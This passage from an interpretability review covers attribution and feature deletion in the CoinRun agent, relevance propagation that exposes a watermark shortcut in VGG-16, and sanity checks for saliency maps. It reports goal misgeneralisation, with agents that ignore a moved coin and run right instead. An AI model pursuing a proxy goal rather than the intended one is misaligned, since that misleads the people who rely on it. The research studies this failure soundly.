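Optimisation, which had produced recognisable fur and ears for GoogLeNet, produced only featureless clouds of colour for every layer of the CoinRun network after the first. Hilton and colleagues changed the amount of jitter, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives and retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics. None of these changes made a noticeable difference. They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual skill. A network can recognise a buzzsaw by a small configuration of pixels, a shortcut that works on frames from the game but behaves unpredictably on the arbitrary images that an optimiser generates.

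They used dataset examples instead. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation to a few thousand frames of play to group the channels of one layer, then displayed the patches that activated each group most strongly. They labelled the groups by hand. Some labels were definite, such as "coin", but one was "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?"

A feature's strongest examples can fail to show everything it responds to. When the team searched each screen position separately for the frames that activated the coin feature most, they found that it also responded to the speed square in the top left corner when that square was white, which meant the agent was running right at full speed. So the feature labelled "coin" also carried information about moving right.

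To find which features mattered, the team computed integrated gradients from the layer's activations to the value estimate, with zero activation as the baseline. Grouping channels by attribution worked better than grouping them by activation. The team computed the groups from thousands of frames and used the same set for the whole game, whereas *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* needed new groups for each photograph. The interface showed the groups as coloured patches over the game. Coins usually had positive attribution, which the team called "good news", and enemies usually had negative attribution.

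Some attributions had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the next. The team's best guess was that correlations in the game caused this. They gave the example of coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. By the same reasoning, it could add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin.

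The interface also helped to explain errors. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step. The team traced this to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall and that the network had mistaken for a coin.

### Deleting the buzzsaw feature

Each feature in the interface is a direction v in the space of channel activations. To delete it, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the following layer by

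P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. The edited layer then ignores whatever part of the activations lies along v. With three channels and v = (0, 1, 0), for example, activations of (2, 5, 1) have the same effect as (2, 0, 1). The actual directions were each close to a single channel, so the edit was nearly the same as ablating that channel at every position in every frame.

The team deleted the buzzsaw feature in one copy of the network and the feature for left-moving enemies in another. They ran each model on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit.

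| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature deleted | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature deleted | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deleting the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common, while other kinds of death stayed about as common as before. This is strong evidence that the feature was labelled correctly, because general damage to the network would have increased deaths of every kind, and deleting a platform detector would have given the agent trouble landing its jumps.

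The other edit was less precise. Deaths from left-moving enemies rose from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent, but deaths from right-moving ones also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent. Hilton and colleagues report that neither edit had a statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, and point out that enemies can change direction. An enemy might have approached unnoticed while moving left and then turned before the collision. That explanation is plausible, but the team offered it after seeing the result. The feature may also respond weakly to right-moving enemies. Replaying the fatal levels would show how many of the right-moving enemies had just turned round.

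Making the buzzsaws invisible shows how much of the agent's buzzsaw detection the team had found. It raised the original agent's failures due to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 32.20 per cent of levels. Deleting the feature raised them to 12.76 per cent, about 39 per cent of that increase. The team repeated the editing procedure, but couldn't get beyond about 50 per cent without harming other abilities. So the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, a kind of redundancy that nobody had measured for GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors.

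The edits test the labels better than the attribution values. Attribution estimated each feature's effect on the value estimate, but deaths depend on the policy, and the edited layer feeds both. A feature could therefore have passed this test even if its attribution was badly wrong. The team also doesn't report editing the coin feature. Deleting it might have made little difference on ordinary levels, because an agent that keeps running right reaches the coin anyway. If so, the result would have been an early sign that the coin mattered less than it appeared to in the interface.

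### One readable layer and two raters

All these features came from the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues found the other layers much harder to interpret. They had designed the network to be easier to interpret, and the choice that seemed to matter most was using five convolutional layers instead of twelve, which concentrated the object detectors in one place. Later layers seemed to combine objects in ways that were hard to decipher. The explanation therefore covers which objects the network detects, but not most of the processing between detecting them and choosing an action.

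CoinRun's random generation places objects in new arrangements, and the readable layer detects these objects. This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis: people can usually make sense of a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. To test it, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of game levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network for interpretability.

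The share of features rated interpretable, averaged over both raters and both networks, rose from 20 per cent with 100 training levels to 35 per cent with 3,000 and 84 per cent with 100,000. The success rate on unseen levels also rose, from about 63 to 99 per cent. The raters often disagreed. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rated 52.5 per cent of features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent.

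Hilton and colleagues admit that the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, though they weren't told. A network trained on few levels can memorise how long each one takes, which makes the graph of its value estimate smoother. The raters also stopped once they thought the trend was clear. The team calls the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

Another problem with the scoring is that the ratings partly measure how plausible the attribution looked, which better blinding wouldn't fix. Raters considered whether the attribution "made sense", and background objects were not supposed to matter. But the networks trained on 100 levels seem to have used background objects to recognise levels they had memorised, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted the background would have received a low score.

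*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The network was modelled on Hilton's, also with five convolutional layers, and trained on unlimited levels of a maze game in which the agent collects three coloured keys and then a gem. Some channels in the first layer specialised in one object. Later channels mostly didn't, and the same channels responded to every key and to the gem, at different strengths. An earlier study of a maze with only one target, a piece of cheese, had found dedicated cheese channels. Varied levels are evidently not enough to give each object its own channel. The hypothesis might survive this, since the game lacked diversity in one respect, the order of the keys, but it is difficult to refute if every such result can be attributed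 to some missing diversity.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun has a similar gap in its diversity. The coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that heads for either gets the same reward. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained new agents on ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level, collecting the coin only when they bumped into it.

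jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a companion post (jbkjr is Koch's username), report that they also ran the network that Hilton's team had published. It did the same thing. This matters for judging the original explanation, because the failure might otherwise have been peculiar to the new agents.

Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure. They later called it goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They use "goal" to mean a description that helps predict behaviour, and they don't assume that the network represents the goal anywhere. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels made the failure much less common.

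When two features coincide throughout training, it is hard to predict which one an agent will follow. In another of Koch and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always followed colour and went to the star. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually had more influence than colour in their maze agents, and that preferences from an earlier stage of training persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else. They could predict much of this from an agent's training history using a model with few parameters. The ordinary CoinRun levels don't make the agent choose between features, so its success on them doesn't show which one it follows.

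jbkjr and Langosco then applied Hilton's tools to the altered levels. On an ordinary level, the interface had shown positive attribution on the coin. On the altered levels, it generally showed none. The grouping of features changed as well. Ordinary frames had given one clear coin feature, whereas the altered frames gave several features whose examples contained coins, some of them together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco considered this somewhat inconclusive, since the network was still sensitive to the coin in some way. A plot of the value estimate over a whole episode was clearer. It may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view.

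In a comment on the post, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the analysis. The altered levels came from a newer version of the game that lacked the grey speed squares, so they differed from the training levels in more than the position of the coin. The researchers had also used the altered frames both to choose the features and to compute the attributions. The original coin feature might have had some attribution on those frames, but too little for the method to select it.

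Hilton also pointed out that a fall in attribution has two possible causes. Suppose the coin feature normally has an activation of 4 and an average gradient of 0.5, giving an attribution of 2. Its attribution would fall to 0.5 if the activation dropped to 1, meaning that the network barely detected the moved coin, or if the gradient dropped to 0.125, meaning that the network detected the coin as before but the value estimate depended on it less. He suspected a mixture of both. He also warned against reading too much into the examples that contained coins. Dataset examples show only the most extreme activations, so coins can appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins little weight. This had happened in his own interface, where every example for one feature contained a buzzsaw, although in play the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw.

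### False, or true of something else

The explanation that the coin raised the agent's value estimate may have been false. Or it may have been true on ordinary levels, and readers' only mistake may have been to infer from it that the agent was pursuing the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later, retitled version of the paper by Koch and colleagues, provides the best evidence that the coin did not raise these agents' value estimates, even on ordinary levels. The researchers compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin visible. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Heatmaps alone would not have settled the question. They highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the researchers found the signs of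 the attributions hard to interpret and concluded only that the wall seemed more important.

However, these agents had a different architecture from Hilton's, played the newer version of the game and trained for a tenth as long. Three simple functions show what would need testing in the published network. Let c be 1 if the coin is in view and w be 1 if the end wall is in view, and use integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

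| Value estimate | Coin's attribution at the end | Effect of deleting the coin at the end | Coin's attribution away from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | none | 0 |
| min(1, c + w) | 0.5 | none | 1 |
| c × w | 0.5 | falls from 1 to 0 | 0 |

The later agents behave like the function w. The published agent had positive attribution on the coin at the end of the level and generally none when the coin was elsewhere, which fits c × w, a value estimate that counts the coin only beside the wall. The yellow-brown shape that the network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall. This interpretation is tentative because Hilton objects to the altered levels and these functions are much simpler than a network. Deleting only the coin from ordinary end-of-level frames would test it directly, but neither team reports doing this with the published agent.

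If c × w is roughly right, the original explanation was accurate for every training level but gave no reason to expect the agent to pursue a coin elsewhere. "Good news" was an apt name for positive attribution to a forecast, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about what the agent wants.

Even a perfect explanation of the value estimate might not have predicted the agent's behaviour. Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, so a policy that followed it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. "Move right" predicts this result better than "reach the end of the level", which had seemed a good description of the agent's goal after the coin test.

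Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a separately trained CoinRun agent did not represent the coin. They trained helper networks on the altered levels to decide when a more capable agent should take over. A helper that received the game image switched to that agent 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A helper that received only the first agent's internal state, from its second-to-last layer, switched less often with the coin visible (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. This suggests that the second-to-last layer no longer carried information about the coin. It doesn't rule out a coin detector in an earlier layer, where Hilton's team found theirs, and the helper may have failed to use information that was present.

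*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) included a direct test from the start. It studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The researchers added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe in recorded game states, keeping the rest the same. If the value estimate reflected the rule, it should be highest when both were present. It was in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from choosing among the four combinations at random. The prediction came from the game's rules, not from interpreting a heatmap. As in CoinRun, though, the result concerns the value estimate and not the policy, and the agent collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of its episodes.

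## Finding a watermark that an image classifier relies on

Photo collections contain coincidences like the one in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. In ImageNet, the collection used to train most of the classifiers described here, many pictures of certain objects have watermarks. A network can learn to associate faint white lettering with the label "safe". Researchers call such a shortcut a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

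In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues found this shortcut in a version of the VGG-16 network by combining attribution with dataset examples. They regard *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as an informal proof of concept, because its attribution relied on a linear approximation and its pictures showed only what activates a channel most. Their method changes both the attribution and the pictures.

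### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a class score and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to that neuron's sum, zⱼ. When neuron j holds relevance Rⱼ, neuron i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ,

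and its own relevance is the total it receives from all the neurons above it. The shares of each neuron add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from whatever the network's constant terms absorb.

In an invented example, a photograph of a safe has two regions, a watermark with activation 1 and a dial with activation 2. A stroke channel weights the watermark by 4 and the dial by 1, so its value is 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. A metal channel weights them by 1 and 2, so its value is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The score for "safe" is the stroke channel plus twice the metal channel, or 6 + 10 = 16. Of the metal channel's 10, 2 comes from the watermark and 8 from the dial.

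| Relevance passed back | To the watermark | To the dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the stroke channel | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through the metal channel | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Activation times gradient also gives 6 and 10. The two methods always agree under this basic rule if the network has only ReLU and linear layers, so both give 0 to each input of min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1. In practice, researchers modify the rule to get steadier heatmaps. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 6 and −2 and has a relevance of 4. The basic rule passes back 6 and −2, while a common variant ignores negative contributions and passes back 4 and 0. The variant's heatmap is easier to read, but it no longer shows that removing the second input would raise the neuron's output. Achtibat and colleagues use different rules in different parts of the network, following earlier recommendations,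 so their relevance values partly reflect those choices.

An ordinary heatmap adds the channels together, as in the bottom row of the table. Concept Relevance Propagation keeps them apart by setting the relevance of every channel except the chosen ones to zero on the way back:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) δⱼ Rⱼ,

where δⱼ is 1 if neuron j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing the stroke channel leaves only the top row, 4 on the watermark and 2 on the dial. Choosing several channels in one layer adds their maps, while choosing channels in different layers keeps only the relevance that passes through both.

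Separating the channels can correct a false impression given by an ordinary heatmap. In one of the paper's examples, the heatmap for "dog" emphasised the eye, although the fur channel had contributed more in total. The eye looked brighter because its channel's relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, while the fur channel's was spread over much of the body.

### Choosing examples by their contribution

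Dataset examples are usually the images that activate a channel most. Relevance maximisation instead selects the images for which the channel is most relevant to an output.

Activation and relevance can rank images differently because a strong activation may have no effect later in the network. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two channels. An image with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 6 gives 0, so neither channel contributes anything through that neuron. An image with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 gives 2, and x₁ receives positive relevance. The first image is therefore the better example of x₁ by activation, but the second is better by relevance. Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between average activation and average relevance across the neurons of one channel in a ResNet.

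For channel 350 in a late layer of VGG-16, the most activating images showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. The images for which the channel was most relevant showed alligators, crocodiles and limousines, mostly grey. On the ambulance image that activated it most, the channel ranked 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8 per cent of the total, while on the top alligator image it ranked second, with 5.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the channel detects a coarse pattern that the network uses mainly for reptile scales. Someone who saw only the most activating images would have had little reason to think of reptiles. *VITAL* similarly multiplies activations by relevance before matching them in optimised images, because activation alone lets in irrelevant features.

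### White strokes or written characters

The photograph of the safe had a watermark across the middle, and the heatmap for "safe" showed a horizontal band of relevance there. Achtibat and colleagues added up the relevance inside that band for each channel in one layer and ranked the channels, with channel 361 near the top.

The leading channels appeared to respond to white strokes, based on the images that activated them most. For channel 361, these images included spider webs and whiskers. When the researchers selected images by relevance instead, they found that most showed written characters, and concluded that the network used these channels to detect lettering.

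They then searched for other classes in which channel 361 had high relevance. These included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and many of the pictures carried similar watermarks, some of them hard to see. In heatmaps for this channel alone, the relevance fell on the lettering. But the channel also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. The channel is therefore better described as detecting white strokes, although the network uses it most often for written characters. Deleting it to remove the watermark shortcut could also make the network worse at recognising pumas.

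To find out how much the watermark mattered, the researchers set the 20 channels with the most relevance inside the band to zero, one after another. Confidence in "safe" fell, but they judged from the curve that the watermark channels had helped the network without being decisive. The network apparently had other evidence that the object was a safe.

In another experiment, on 250 photographs and the last convolutional layer of the standard VGG-16, removing the 20 most relevant of 512 channels lowered the output by 95 per cent on average. Removing the least relevant first left more than 15 per cent of the output until about 508 had been removed, partly because this order starts with channels that count against the class. So the relevance ranking predicts the effects of removing channels. The comparison with the safe is rough, since the network and layer differ, but it suggests that the label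 depended on much more than the channels that responded to the watermark.

The experiment doesn't show that the network would recognise the safe without its watermark, because channels outside the top 20 may also carry information about the lettering. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could still avoid many buzzsaws after Hilton's team deleted its buzzsaw feature. Painting over the watermark and leaving the channels alone would test more directly whether the network needs the watermark. One photograph is also too little evidence for Achtibat and colleagues' claim that the experiment verifies that the network works correctly on safes without watermarks.

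The same procedure gave a different result for "swimming trunks". The most relevant channels responded to the man's skin, hair and upper body, and to the water around him. When the researchers removed the channels for bare skin, confidence fell quickly. This drop shows that the test can reveal strong dependence on a shortcut, which makes the result for the safe more informative.

In their experiment on skin lesions, the researchers tested a shortcut by both adding and removing it. Some photographs in the training data show coloured plasters, and one late channel appeared to detect them. The researchers copied the activations for a plaster into the network's processing of 160 photographs without one, and the score for an ordinary mole rose on average. In 25 other photographs, they replaced the plaster's activations with those for plain skin, and the score fell. These edits changed every channel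 at the plaster's position, so they are better evidence that the network uses plasters than they are for any claim about a single channel.

### Watermarks in other networks and classes

Other researchers had already found that ImageNet classifiers use watermarks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes an earlier finding that VGG-16 recognises cartons partly by watermarks in Chinese characters. *Mark My Words* (2023) examined which other ImageNet classes watermarks affect, and suggested that networks adapted from ImageNet classifiers may inherit the problem. *B-cos Networks* (2022) studied networks designed to be explainable, and found that the 500 images that most activated a watermark neuron came from only a fraction of the classes.

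If a watermark is more common in some classes than in others, it would help a network classify images, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports such an intervention for the apple class "granny smith", whose training images contain many watermarks from the photograph agency iStockphoto. Adding that watermark to test images made the classifier wrongly apply the label more often, while it missed about as many real Granny Smiths as before. This shows that a watermark can make a classifier more likely to apply an object's label even when it looks nothing like the object. It doesn't confirm the role of channel 361, which belongs to another case.

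### Whether people could detect a black border

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations helped non-experts. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on photographs. For one network, only the pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes had a thick black border, so the border was a clue to the label. For the other, every picture had the border, so it didn't help predict the label.

All the test photographs had borders, and the researchers established the correct answers by cropping the borders out. In the pictures they selected for the first network, cropping lowered the score of the explained class by at least 20 per cent, and by 31.2 per cent on average. In those for the second network, it changed the score by less than 2 per cent. The test therefore included no intermediate cases, where the border mattered a little.

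The team recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, judged whether the border had influenced the prediction, and rated their confidence.

| Method | Right when the border mattered | Right when it did not | Right overall | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
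| Concept Relevance Propagation with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 77.0% |

People shown integrated gradients did hardly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, yet they reported the highest confidence of any group. Clarity ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. Heatmaps from ordinary relevance propagation were rated clearest, at 71.8 per cent, but the people who saw them were right only 56.6 per cent of the time. The combined method was rated least clear, at 64.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that its explanations gave people more to take in. Even with those explanations, people wrongly blamed the border in 27.4 per cent of the cases where it had no influence.

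The difference between 56.6 and 80.9 per cent is the most useful comparison, because both methods calculate relevance in much the same way. The second group also saw a breakdown by channel, with examples and a suggested name for each channel. A program generated the names, and the researchers, who already knew that the study was about a border, refined them when they thought it necessary. The study doesn't separate the effect of the names from that of the examples and heatmaps, so some of the improvement may have come from the researchers' wording. The researchers also say that they chose groups of 25 so that the differences in accuracy would become significant, which leaves it unclear whether they calculated the number beforehand.

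Participants knew which artefact to look for, which limits the result more seriously. Checking an explanation for signs of a border is much easier than noticing an unexpected influence among hundreds of channels. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may have affected the outcome, and leave detecting unknown flaws to future work.

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, partly addresses this concern. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers were interviewed while they investigated mistakes by CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They saw each picture's true label but had to work out the cause of the mistake themselves. They began with attributions and examples for CLIP's internal components, and later received sliders that could suppress a component or double its activation.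 Seven recognised that words written in the picture had caused a mistake, and all eight recognised a gender bias in how CLIP labelled people's jobs.

So experts can find some flaws without being told what to look for. But the interviews had no comparison group, and each flaw came with examples where the network was visibly wrong. The watermark on the safe was harder to notice because the network's answer was correct. Tests where the analyst must find an unknown flaw provide stronger evidence.

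All eight interview participants corrected both kinds of mistake with the sliders, including some who hadn't identified the flaw or the component responsible. A successful correction is therefore weak evidence that a participant's explanation was right. Six participants said they based their trust mainly on how the model responded to their changes. That is a better basis than plausibility, but only if they predict the response before moving the slider.

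### Do the examples agree with the class by construction?

Selecting examples by relevance to a class can make a channel seem more specific than it is, a problem that selecting by activation avoids. Suppose a channel responds equally to every thin white line. In ImageNet's pictures of safes, many of these lines belong to watermarks, so an analyst who ranks images by the channel's relevance to "safe" will mostly see lettering. The analyst may conclude that the channel detects text, even though it responds just as strongly to whiskers. Because the class helped to select the examples, they aren't independent evidence for an explanation of that class.

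Errors in attribution can spread in the same way. If relevance propagation assigns too much relevance to a channel on certain images, the heatmaps will highlight that channel and the example search will return those images, so the two will appear to confirm each other.

Achtibat and colleagues present the dependence on the class as an advantage, because they want examples that show how the network uses a channel for a particular output. "Written characters" is a good description of that use but a poor one of everything the channel detects. Their search across classes returned whiskers and webs as well as lettering, so selecting by relevance did not make every example fit the watermark explanation. They recommend looking at both sets of examples, which for channel 361 revealed the difference between the two descriptions.

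A better test would use images that were not used to choose the description. Someone could take pictures of safes without watermarks, add lettering to one copy of each and scribbles of the same thickness and brightness to another, and compare the channel's effect on the score. If the effect were the same for both, "written characters" would be too narrow a description of what the channel detects.

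### Searching a network with text

The researchers started from a heatmap that happened to reveal the watermark. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for such features deliberately.

1. For each neuron or channel, collect the images that activate it most. Thirty were enough in their ImageNet experiments.
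2. Use Concept Relevance Propagation to crop each image to the part that matters to that neuron.
3. Convert the crops into lists of numbers with a model such as CLIP, which gives similar lists to images and text with similar meanings. Average them to get one list for the neuron.
4. Convert a search term such as "watermark" into a list, and rank the neurons by their similarity to it, minus their similarity to an empty phrase.

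For example, if a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty phrase, its score is 0.08. SemanticLens measures each neuron's relevance to a class separately. It selects examples by activation, so the class doesn't determine which images describe the neuron, which removes much of the circularity. But the meaning now comes from CLIP, so any mistakes CLIP makes in describing the crops carry over to the explanation.

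In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the search found neurons for watermarks and other overlaid text. A person inspects any neuron that matches none of the supplied terms better than it matches the empty phrase. Among these unmatched neurons, Dreyer and colleagues found some relevant to the "ox" class that responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. The watermark neuron was also highly relevant to the "safe" class, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the photographs and is not specific to VGG-16.

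They tested the explanation of "ox" with generated pictures that contained an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, but no ox. They measured how often a real picture of an ox got a higher "ox" score than a generated one. With only one of the features, this happened more than 98 per cent of the time, so each feature alone rarely confused the network. With all three, it fell to 91 per cent, and the network put "ox" among its top five labels for more than half of the generated pictures. The audit had therefore found a combination that affected the output, but judging the features by their high relevance alone would have overestimated the effect of each one.

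The researchers also ran studies with over 218 people to check their automatic measures of how clear a neuron's examples are, how similar two neurons seem and whether a neuron has several meanings. The measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. They help people choose networks they can interpret, but don't show whether the neurons affect the output as described.

A more demanding test used a VGG-16 network that detects melanoma. SemanticLens identified neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, all of which should be irrelevant to the diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on pictures without these artefacts improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to them. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by over 20 per cent. Only retraining, with artefacts pasted at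 random into the training pictures, greatly reduced the sensitivity.

Labarta and colleagues report a more encouraging case, using an extended version of SemanticLens. A medical version of CLIP misclassified a picture of a melanoma with the word "regular" overlaid on it, until the user suppressed one component that responded to text. But a correction that works on one picture may not work on others, as their participants also pointed out. In the melanoma network, 40 neurons with apparently accurate labels accounted for only a small part of the artefacts' effect. The 20 channels removed for the safe may likewise have been only part of what the network used to detect the watermark, in which case it mattered more than the experiment suggested.

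## Heatmaps tested by scrambling the network and deleting pixels

A heatmap revealed the watermark on the safe by showing a band of relevance across the photograph. But a heatmap can look just as convincing when it depends very little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and drew the heatmaps again. Some methods produced nearly the same picture as before. Other researchers delete the highlighted pixels and measure how the output changes. Both approaches try to judge heatmaps without asking people whether they look right.

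### Random weights and shuffled labels

A network with random weights can serve as a null model because it lacks the mechanism a heatmap is meant to reveal, such as a way of recognising birds. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input. After each step they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised individual layers on their own, and repeated the test on small networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing.

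Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Those from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, however much of the network was scrambled. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU, which makes the heatmap cleaner. Heatmaps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed.

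With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. The attributions had changed a great deal, though a viewer would hardly have noticed, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are 0 and get an attribution of 0 whatever the gradient, so even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit.

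In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. On new images these networks did no better than chance. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. An analyst could easily have mistaken either map for an explanation of how the network recognised a zero.

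### Why an edge detector can pass for an explanation

An edge detector is a simple program that marks where brightness changes sharply. It uses no network and no training, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled the heatmaps of the methods that failed their tests. Most people also expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline, so a viewer who sees that outline in a heatmap is inclined to believe the explanation.

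Convolution helps explain the resemblance. Suppose a network slides one filter along a row of pixels, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. At each position the filter computes three times the pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. The row below, part of a longer one, has a dark area on the left and a bright area on the right.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
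| Filter result | 2 | 2 | −2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient of the output | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each pixel affects the filter result at its own position and at the one to its left. In a uniform area, both results are positive, so the gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, whether the area is dark or bright. Only the two pixels beside the edge have different gradients. A heatmap of these gradients would therefore show the edge, even though the weights 3 and −1 could have been chosen at random. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a 3 × 3 filter and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

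### Objections to the randomisation tests

In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a correct heatmap of the trained network may look much like a heatmap of a scrambled one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this confounds the test, and that ImageNet photographs have the same problem because most show one centred object.

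They designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In one, they put photographs from two groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso when applied to the trained network, but both objects when applied to an untrained one. The method also passed when the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

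So Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model, and the 2018 results don't justify saying that it never does. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example heatmaps for artificial tasks. For an ordinary photograph of one centred object, the Guided Backpropagation map still can't show whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model. Their more worrying conclusion is that passing the test proves very little, since both methods they studied passed the revised version.

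A different objection concerns how researchers measure the change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly when researchers scrambled the weights, but did much better than gradients and integrated gradients when they blurred the highlighted parts of the image and measured the drop in the output. Part of the reason lies in a common measure of similarity between images, SSIM. For two heatmaps A and B, it includes the factor

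(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

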